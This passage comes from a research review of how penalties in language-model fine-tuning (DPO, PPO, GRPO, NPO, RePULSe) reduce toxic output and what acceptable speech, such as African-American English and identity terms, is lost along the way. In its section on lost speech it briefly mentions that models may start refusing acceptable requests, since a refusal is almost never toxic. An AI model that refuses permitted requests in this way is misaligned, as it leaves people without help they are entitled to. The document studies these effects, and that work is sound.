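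In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the collapse, though it raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well in general use, which suggests that the displacement there is mostly benign, so the finding doesn't mean that DPO usually makes models less safe.

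Displacement and squeezing overlap but are not identical, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms interchangeably. Squeezing predicts that the output that is already most likely will gain probability, while the geometric account predicts gains for outputs that lie in the direction of the update. When OLMo-1B's training began, "No" had a probability of 85%, so "Yes" was not the most likely token.

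### Training on penalties alone

In mathematics, however, penalties work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round. A program gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of the model learned only from the correct attempts, and another only from the wrong ones. For comparison, the team also trained the model with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from both.

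The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly at least once in the given number of attempts. MATH is the test set that goes with the training problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
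| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model trained only on penalties for wrong answers nearly matched PPO and GRPO on the first attempt. It also kept the base model's ability to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the model trained only on rewards lost some of that ability. The gain on AIME at 256 attempts is two problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to what that model achieves when it reasons at length, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

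Zhu and colleagues explain this with essentially the same softmax update, but they describe a gentle redistribution that preserves diversity, whereas Ren and Sutherland describe squeezing. The accounts differ because the penalties applied to different tokens. Zhu and colleagues penalised attempts the model had just produced, which consist mostly of tokens that were likely at the time. Ren and Sutherland penalised responses from a fixed dataset, many of which were unlikely for the model being trained. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, stayed close to the base model's under penalties alone and fell quickly under rewards alone.

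*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where penalising an output works particularly well. When several next tokens are about equally likely, for instance because a problem has several standard solutions, penalising one of them moves its probability mainly to the others, and very unlikely tokens hardly gain.

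The update also has little effect on most of the harmless words in a wrong answer. If a token had a probability of 0.99, one penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01 times the step size. The model therefore keeps its grammar and common phrases, and the penalty mainly affects positions where the model had real alternatives.

### From mathematics to harmful speech

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that results like these reflect a general advantage of prohibitions. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on who is asking and why, and on qualities that interact, such as detail and brevity. In Cheng's view, prohibitions are discrete and can be checked one at a time, and as they accumulate, they rule out answers until almost all that remain are acceptable. Cheng offers no new experiments, and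 concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences.

The argument is strongest for rules such as "do not reveal private data". It is weaker for toxicity, because a slur can be an attack or a quotation depending on the conversation.

Cheng also claims that a new prohibition never reopens a region that an earlier one closed. That holds for a list of rules, but not for finite penalties on probabilities. In the hostile example from the previous section, extending the penalty to veiled insults made overt ones more common again.

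The outputs that can replace the penalised one matter more. Zhu and colleagues' model could already solve 63% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts, so when a wrong answer became less likely, there was usually a correct one that could become more likely. A model that occasionally answers an ordinary question with an insult is in a similar position, because most of its other replies are civil.

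If each kind of reply to the hostile prompt (80% overt insults, 15% veiled, 5% civil) is treated as a single token, six penalties on overt insults with a step of 1 reduce them to 2.5%. Veiled insults rise to 93.2%, and civil replies fall slightly, to 4.3%. Had the ratio of veiled insults to civil replies stayed at 3 to 1, about 24% of replies would be civil. The squeeze therefore adds to the harm that rescaling alone would cause.

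The reward is also less reliable when it comes from a reward model than when it comes from checking a mathematical answer. A wrong number is wrong whatever the other attempts look like, but whether a reward model's score counts as positive or negative depends on the baseline, so examples no longer divide neatly into the two groups, as Zhu and colleagues point out. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) tries using penalties alone outside mathematics, to train models to find the right spot on a computer screen. It has no correct answers to train on, and starts from the idea that a model's least confident predictions are probably wrong even when its most confident ones can't be trusted. This idea has no obvious equivalent for insults, which a model may produce with great confidence.

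There is little direct evidence on harmful speech. According to Cheng, one study found that unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing selected content, matched the safety of training on human feedback with 2% of the computation. Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is closer to the subject and turned out badly, but it used pairs rather than penalties alone. Success in mathematics is a reason to expect penalties to work where the model's next most likely reply is acceptable, but it is a poor guide to prompts where most of the likely replies are harmful.

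### When rewards and penalties act together

Most developers combine penalties with rewards, so the effect of a penalty alone may not predict its role in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025; current version October 2026). They had the fully trained model answer held-out prompts and used these answers to represent the outcome of training. Then, at each of several earlier stages, they computed whether the rewarding and penalising parts of the update each made those final answers more or less likely.

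Wang and colleagues first tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that uses only examples of what to avoid. They applied it to Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to remove a set of facts about fictitious authors. The penalties pushed the models towards their final answers at every stage the team checked, which they interpreted as stable steering towards alternatives. This result is partly built into the measure, because the training had no rewards and only the penalties could have led to those answers. A steady push also doesn't show whether the answers were good.

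In PPO and GRPO, the penalties did not steer the model this way. The rewarded samples consistently pushed the model towards its final answers, and the penalised samples pushed it away by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the model exploring instead of settling too early, but they acknowledge their measure can't show whether the exploration finds better answers. Their interpretation fits the entropy results from mathematics, where PPO and GRPO lost less variety than training on rewards alone and more than training on penalties alone.

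With DPO, the rewards had the most influence on the model's outputs for prompts like those in training. For related but unfamiliar prompts, the rewards had more influence at first and the penalties had more later. Removing either the rewards or the penalties made the model worse, even when the removed part had been pushing the model away from its final answers.

These experiments concerned helpfulness, tool use and the removal of facts, and their main results don't test toxic output. Still, they show that the one-step arithmetic can't fully predict the result of training. In PPO, penalising an insult moves probability to its likely alternatives in that step, but the next batch of rewards and penalties may move it elsewhere.

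### Why penalties on fixed samples can run away

Rewarding a good token pushes its logit up in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so the push fades as the token becomes certain. Penalising a token pushes its logit down in proportion to the same factor, so the push grows towards its full strength as π approaches zero, and stays there.

On fixed samples, nothing stops this. If training penalises token C in the four-token example five times, the probabilities become 0.975, 0.024, 0.00002 and 0.0007. C was already below 0.001 after three updates. The last two updates barely lowered it in absolute terms, but they cut B from 0.114 to 0.024, although B was never penalised. Runaway penalties of this kind also ruined Le Roux and colleagues' mathematics model.

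When the samples come from the current policy, a penalised output is sampled less often as its probability falls, so the penalties mostly stop by themselves. For the same reason, training may never sample the rarest bad outputs. PPO also limits the penalties within each batch. With the setting that Zhu and colleagues used, a penalty on a token stops having an effect once the token's probability has fallen to 80% of its value when the batch was sampled. Even so, their model got worse after hundreds of updates on penalties alone.

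DPO weakens its own pushes as the gap between the two responses widens, but this can happen late. The strength of both pushes is β(1 − a), where a rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap grows. With β = 0.1, the gap in log-probability has to grow by about 30 before the pushes fall to a tenth of their initial strength. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that process images as well as text, attributes squeezing to dispreferred responses that already have a low probability under the model. The push from these easy examples often remains large and noisy despite DPO's weighting.

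NPO reduces the weight of a penalised example once the current model has become much less likely to produce it than the starting model was. This addresses runaway updates more directly than DPO does. DPO's weighting depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so its updates can stay strong while both responses become less likely.

Luo and colleagues show that the error signal from a penalty grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, whereas the signal from a reward shrinks fastest there. To counter this, they compute the gradient at a slightly shifted point, shifted in opposite directions for rewards and penalties. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall in probability of dispreferred ones and stopped the most likely response from becoming more probable. A version that shifts only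 the model's last layer needs less computation, and it improved DPO on several models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Other methods control when or where penalties apply. Wang and colleagues vary the penalties' strength during training, and report better results than standard DPO, PPO and GRPO on every task they tried. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for each token to identify harmful updates before they happen.

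A brake limits the damage to other outputs, but it doesn't make an acceptable reply more likely than a harmful one that the scorer misses. That requires rewarding the acceptable reply too, though the reward can be small. When Zhu and colleagues added rewards for correct answers that were a tenth as strong as the penalties, first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 76.6%, and the decline during long training did not occur.

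## How far do penalties reduce toxic output?

In published experiments, penalties have cut toxic output by about a fifth to nine tenths, depending on the method, the prompts and how toxic output was counted. Almost all of these experiments used small base models. Toxic output becomes harder to reduce as it becomes rarer, because training produces fewer examples to penalise.

### How researchers measure toxicity

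The most common test of toxic output is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of almost 100,000 sentence beginnings from web pages. A model continues each one, and a toxicity classifier scores the continuation from 0 (not toxic) to 1. Many researchers use Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 on part of the set and found that about 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. Classifier errors, such as flagging some acceptable speech, affect these figures.

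Researchers usually sample several continuations per prompt because a model's output varies. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the mean and maximum toxicity scores, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Four continuations with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.25 and a maximum of 0.90. Four that each score 0.25 have the same mean, but none is toxic.

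The last two measures rise with the number of samples. If every continuation had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, 16% of prompts would produce at least one toxic text in 4 samples, and 66% would in 25. A tenfold lower rate would reduce the 66% to 10%, less than a sevenfold improvement. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 continuations per prompt from each of four untreated models and found at least one toxic text for 32% to 35% of non-toxic prompts. Their models and classifier differed, but a figure so far below 66% suggests that toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

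### Whole texts and single sentences

In an early experiment, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to penalise the toxic sentence instead of the whole text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they trained GPT-2 Large with PPO and a KL term, using toxicity scores from Perspective to calculate the rewards. One version of the model received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score at the end of each text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score of the text before that sentence minus the score with the sentence included.

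Suppose a text's toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the three sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. They add up to −0.55, which is the whole-text reward of 0.45 minus 1. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both versions rank complete texts identically. The sentence rewards put most of the penalty on the second sentence, where the toxicity appeared, whereas a single reward at the end doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

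The table gives the highest toxicity score among four samples, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under a larger model. It is a rough guide to fluency, and lower is better.

| Training | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Whole-text rewards lowered the maximum toxicity score by 32% and sentence rewards lowered it by 58%, with almost no loss of fluency. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so both reductions may look larger than they are. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because both were trained and tested with the same classifier. Sentence rewards require more computation because the classifier has to score the text after every sentence.

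### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for GPT-2 Large that look even better. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation is 25.4% for the untreated model, 4.4% after PPO and 2.6% after DPO. The average maximum toxicity score falls by much less, from 0.385 to 0.218 after PPO and 0.180 after DPO, since a moderate drop in scores can bring many texts below the threshold. DPO's output is also less varied. However, two older methods for reducing toxicity score worse than the untreated model in the same table, so the figures probably come from different test runs and the size of these reductions is uncertain.

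Coalson and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions, training small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. One method used DPO after this training to make toxic continuations less likely, and another removed toxic documents beforehand. Their own method, IF-Guide, penalises parts of the training text. It estimates how much training on each token makes the model more likely to write toxic continuations, and subtracts a similar estimate for harmless ones. It then selects the tokens with the highest scores and their neighbours, up to 2% of the text, and reverses the sign of the training loss on them. This amounts to a reward of +1 for most tokens and −1 for the selected ones.

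The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, produced at least one toxic text in 25 samples. The implicit toxicity column uses a second classifier trained to detect content such as stereotypes. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts | Perplexity |
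|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 84.8 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 18.7 |
| Toxic documents removed | 35.7 | 51.3 | 20.1 | 41.0 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3 | 69.2 | 17.4 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

DPO roughly halved the figure for non-toxic prompts but lowered the figure for toxic prompts by less than a fifth. It multiplied the odds by almost the same factor in both cases, 0.42 for non-toxic prompts and 0.40 for toxic ones. Under the formula for the best policy, a fixed penalty multiplies the odds that a single output is toxic by the same factor, whatever those odds were before. The figures here count prompts rather than single outputs, so the close match may be partly luck, but the two factors were also similar in the other three models.

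Filtering did better than DPO overall, but it had an advantage because it used the same classifier as the test. In the Reddit experiment by Snell and colleagues, penalising toxic comments worked better than filtering them out, so methods evidently differ in how well they use bad examples.

IF-Guide reduced toxicity most, but it raised perplexity by almost a fifth and made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Coalson and colleagues think more training data would reduce both effects. The penalty itself may also be partly responsible, because it acts on fixed text and has no lower limit, like the runaway penalties in the previous section. When the team instead applied IF-Guide to models that had already finished pretraining, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. IF-Guide and filtering both reduced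 implicit toxicity by a smaller proportion than explicit toxicity, whereas DPO reduced each by a little over a quarter.

Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on which samples it learns from. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, with PPO, using a hate-speech classifier for rewards. For each pair of training rounds, they estimated how each sample affected the resulting policy, removed up to a tenth of the samples with the most harmful effect, and retrained on the rest. This reached the same toxicity as standard PPO more than three times as fast, although each step took about 1.5 times as long.

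Liu and colleagues measured toxicity with a separate classifier, in case the policy had merely learned to exploit errors in the reward. However, that classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, and the test texts were in English. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes similar experiments on the same model and adds two English classifiers. Under all four classifiers in that study, including the one that supplied the rewards, the best versions of PPO with selected updates ended with roughly a tenth of the toxicity of standard PPO. Standard PPO therefore stopped well short of what the same reward could achieve. The advantage of selecting updates almost disappeared when the selection used a different criterion.

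### Why rare outputs are hard to penalise

Cutting toxicity by 90% still leaves many toxic replies from a chatbot that answers billions of queries, and progress from reinforcement learning slows long before toxic replies are as rare as one in a million.

Training directly lowers the probability of a toxic output only when the model samples that output. Zhao and colleagues also describe two ways an output can become less likely indirectly, without appearing in a batch. Training may raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for this one, or it may penalise a similar output.

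A rough calculation shows how quickly the direct effect fades. Suppose that every output has its own adjustable score, as in the simplified model used earlier to explain collapse. One toxic output has probability p and a reward of −R, and all others have a reward of 0. When p is small, training changes it at the rate

d/dt log p ≈ −cRp

where c is a number between 1 and 2 that depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The p on the right is there because training samples the output only a fraction p of the time. The solution is

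1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + cRt

so 1/p grows steadily, and each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. The table assumes batches of 500.

| Toxic share | Toxic replies per billion | Toxic samples in training | Relative time for the next tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 5 per batch | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 2 batches | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 20 batches | 100 |
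| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 batches | 10,000 |

Doubling the penalty R halves all the times in the table, but to keep up the original pace, the penalty would have to grow tenfold with every tenfold reduction in toxic output. Updates would then become erratic, with long periods of little change and occasional very large changes. Real networks can reduce toxic output faster than the table suggests, because penalising one insult also makes similar insults less likely.

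Consistent with this, REINFORCE and PPO stalled in Zhao and colleagues' two-token experiment with DistilGPT2. The team calculated the exact probability of a listed swear word by adding its probability in first position to its probability in second position after each of the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens.

The signal also disappears at the other extreme, when a model's sampled answers to a harmful request are all equally bad, so all advantages are zero. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, add a safety instruction to the prompt during training so that some samples are safe, then remove it when they test the model.

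### A second model that looks for bad outputs

RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues' method, avoids waiting for bad outputs by training a second model, the sampler, to produce them. The sampler aims at a distribution proportional to

π(y | x) × e^(−k r(y))

where π is the current policy, r is the reward and k is a positive constant. Apart from using the current policy in place of the starting model, this is the formula for the best policy with the sign of the reward reversed. If one output in a thousand is an insult with a reward of −2, all others have a reward of 0 and k is 5, insults make up about 96% of the sampler's target. The factor π directs the search towards bad outputs that the policy is relatively likely to produce.

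In each round, the sampler generates a batch of outputs, and the algorithm weights them to correct for differences between the sampler and its target. Training then lowers the policy's probability of producing these outputs, alongside an ordinary REINFORCE update on the policy's own samples. How strongly training penalises a bad output no longer depends on how often the policy produces it. In the simplified model, each tenfold reduction in bad output would take about as long as the last. The sampler's training favours covering many kinds of bad output over producing one kind very reliably.

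In an earlier version of the method, Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the sampler's outputs, with the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. This failed because nearly all of the outputs were bad, so the least bad ones had positive advantages and the policy learned to produce them. The final method instead lowers the probability of every output drawn from the sampler.

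For more realistic tests, the team used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers of up to 100. They trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful answers. A reward model scored the answers, and those below a low threshold counted as bad. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, so the team gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better balance between average performance and the rate of bad answers, especially where that rate was low. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompts, though that test used only ten prompts.

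These results come from runs with a strong KL term, in which the models had almost stopped improving by the end of training. With a weaker KL term, RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough computation, but they haven't shown this for the larger tests. If a model rarely gives bad answers to begin with, the sampler may also have too little to learn from, which could be a serious obstacle to using the method on modern chatbots. And anyone who stole a capable sampler would have a model trained to produce harmful text.

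The squeezing effect is also strongest when training penalises rare outputs. The reported average performance includes the KL penalty, so a severe collapse of the policy would probably have lowered that average. Milder losses of variety could go unnoticed.

Very low rates of bad output are difficult to confirm, whatever the training method. If a test finds no bad outputs in n independent samples, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Zhao and colleagues tested 50,000 answers from each trained SmolLM model. Even if none had been bad, the true rate could have been as high as about 60 per million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a researcher would need about 3 million answers with no bad ones.

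### Harmful answers from recent open models

Web-text prompts suit base models, which continue a text. For chat models, researchers more often measure how many harmful requests a model fulfils. This measure covers much more than toxic language, including help with crimes.

Latif and colleagues took such measurements at successive stages of training for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a recent family of open models. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons at length first. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one response to each prompt from two sets of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of final answers it judged unsafe.

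| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on example answers | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after fine-tuning on example answers | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Post-training as a whole reduced unsafe answers by more than half in every comparison, and in one case by nine tenths. But most of the improvement came from imitating example answers, before any penalties. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning undid only part of that rise on SORRY-Bench in the Instruct branch. The low final rates are therefore poor evidence for penalties. The rise after DPO doesn't show that penalties on harmful answers backfired, however, because the later stages also trained the models for other goals.

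The results depend heavily on what the rewards measure. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of requests, while the version trained on general tasks did so for 55.7%, a higher rate than the base model's.

The rate of unsafe answers can change even without training. Qwen3, another family of open models, lets users switch reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second difference may be due to chance.

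Commercial chatbots also have other safeguards, such as hidden instructions and separate models that block harmful requests or replies. A low rate of harmful output can't be credited to penalties alone, because it also reflects these safeguards and the rest of the training.

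## What acceptable speech is lost along with toxic output?

A penalty lowers the probability of whatever the scorer flags, including some acceptable text. Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text by and about certain groups more often than other text, so training against toxicity can make a model worse at that text in particular. If the errors were spread evenly over all kinds of text, the model's output would only become slightly less varied. Models may also start to refuse acceptable requests, because a refusal is almost never toxic.

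### From classifier errors to lost speech

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people labelled as toxic or not. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) describes two ways in which this data misleads a classifier. Crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with African-American English (AAE) and misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" or "Muslim" are especially common in them, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

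In an invented example, a model can reply to a prompt in either of two dialects, A and B. The classifier flags 90% of toxic replies, but also 5% of acceptable replies in dialect A and 30% in dialect B. Flagged replies get a reward of −2 and the rest get 0. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of each flagged reply by 0.018, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

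| Reply | Before | Of which flagged | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, dialect A | 60% | 3% | 71.9% |
| Acceptable, dialect B | 30% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Toxic | 10% | 9% | 1.5% |

Most toxic replies disappear, but acceptable replies in dialect B also become rarer relative to those in dialect A, which were twice as common and are now 2.7 times as common. Of every 21 penalised replies, 12 were acceptable. Flagged replies in dialect B, which probably have the dialect's most distinctive features, fall from 9% of all replies to 0.2%.

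A heavier penalty would hardly change these figures, because the flagged replies are almost gone already. A heavier penalty matters much more if the reward depends on the classifier's score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Suppose acceptable replies score 0.1 in dialect A and 0.3 in dialect B, and the reward is −2 times the score. With β = 0.5, dialect A goes from twice as common as dialect B to 4.5 times as common. With β = 0.1, it becomes 109 times as common. A small difference in scores can therefore almost eliminate the higher-scoring dialect if β is low enough. Squeezing could make this worse, since it tends to take probability from outputs that are already rare.

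### Early tests on dialect and identity words

In 2021, two teams tested whether real models lose acceptable speech in this way. Neither used reinforcement learning, so their results are good evidence about toxicity classifiers and their training data but only indirect evidence about penalties.

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium. The first trains the model further on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. The third, GeDi, uses a second, smaller model to reweight each possible next token. The fourth generates ten texts and keeps the least toxic.

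The team then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in AAE, the same tweets rewritten in what it calls White-Aligned English, and non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The untreated model's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-Aligned English, and this ratio rose to about 400 as the team increased GeDi's strength.

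That last figure probably exaggerates the practical damage. Perplexity has no upper limit, and it rises sharply when a method gives almost no probability to a word that occurs in the test text. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was almost infinite, so the team used a hundredth of that strength for the main comparison.

Human ratings are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the untreated GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more when the prompt was in AAE, mainly because the models changed the subject. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often for AAE prompts as for White-Aligned ones. Some of the general loss of quality may come from training on comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues also mention a commercial example, Microsoft's chatbot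 Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web text, after documents with high Perspective toxicity scores were removed. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The paper also tested PPLM and an output filter, which generates up to four samples and stops at the first that a separate classifier rates as harmless. When the strictest data filter and the output filter were combined, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples fell from 44% to 1%.

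The strictest data filter made the model worse at predicting text in general, by about as much as shrinking it to a third of its size. The decline was greater for some groups than others, so filtering can create a bias as well as amplify one. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the model had originally predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English (AAE), which the model already predicted poorly, than for White-Aligned tweets.

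Welbl and colleagues warn that even a small difference on such a test can hide a serious bias. For example, an output filter could block 99% of texts about actresses at random and let everything else through. Each text about an actress would keep at least 1% of its original probability, so its negative log-probability would rise by at most log 100, or 4.6. Over 100 tokens, that is at most 0.046 per token, which is tiny compared with the untreated model's 3.4 per token. Yet the filtered model could write about actresses up to a hundred times less often.

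### When most flagged texts are acceptable

Human raters agreed that the methods tested by Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity, but after the strongest treatments they judged most of the continuations with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 to be acceptable. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, but differences in taste can't easily explain such a large disagreement with Perspective. Among texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

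Acceptable speech is lost partly because, as a model's output becomes less toxic, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are acceptable. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of acceptable ones. If 4% of a model's output is toxic, about 23% of the flagged texts are acceptable. If the toxic share falls to 0.1% and the classifier's error rates stay the same, about 93% are. Further training with that classifier would then mostly penalise acceptable text. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether lowering toxicity scores further would reduce toxicity or only worsen the side effects.

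The scores can also show differences between dialects that human raters don't find. After the strictest filtering, 22% of AAE prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of White-Aligned prompts. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found similar levels of toxicity in both.

### Correcting the reward

If biased classifiers cause the problem, a less biased one should help. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried this with reinforcement learning in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a toxicity classifier on 1.8 million comments and gave it five extra tasks, including identifying the religions and ethnic groups mentioned in a comment. A classifier that learns to recognise identities separately should be less likely to treat them as evidence of toxicity. The extra tasks raised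 the share of toxic comments it detected from 71% to 90%, and the share of its flags that were correct from 83% to 89%.

The team then trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO and a KL term, using this classifier to supply the rewards. The reward was negative for toxic text and positive for non-toxic text. The table shows results for prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity columns give the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 20 samples, and perplexity is measured on the text the models generated.

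| Subject of prompt | Toxicity, GPT-2 | Toxicity, after PPO | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5 | 2.2 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4 | 2.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4 | 1.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7 | 1.8 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5 | 3.4 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0 | 2.0 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 45.3 | 2.0 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

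Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the toxicity gap between African and European Americans closed. Perplexity changed little for most groups but rose by a third for religion. The KL term was essential because, without it, the model avoided toxicity by producing text such as "prec prec prec".

The results are encouraging, but they don't show that correcting the classifier caused them. Faal and colleagues didn't train a second policy with an ordinary toxicity classifier, so PPO might have produced equally even results without the correction. Low perplexity on a model's own output shows only that the output is fluent, whereas Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human-written text by and about these groups. Faal and colleagues also didn't test any dialects.

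### Reward models and chat models since 2025

Reward models trained on human preferences penalise many things besides toxicity, and they can share the classifiers' weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, using both the original mainstream English texts and machine translations into AAE. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In mainstream English, one model correctly scored a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN above an answer that gave the PIN, but in AAE it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Errors on a dialect can therefore let harmful answers through as well as penalise acceptable ones.

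All 17 models also scored answers in AAE lower than the same answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAE. If a policy samples answers in both dialects, the AAE answers will tend to have lower advantages, and training will make them rarer even if nothing is wrong with their content. This doesn't happen if the policy already answers only in mainstream English, because the batch contains no AAE answers to compare.

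The machine translations may partly explain this result, because a reward model might give a low score to any text that sounds odd. In an earlier test, AAE speakers rated the output of one of the translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAE version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't usually score. Mire and colleagues also didn't train any policies with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias would reach a chatbot.

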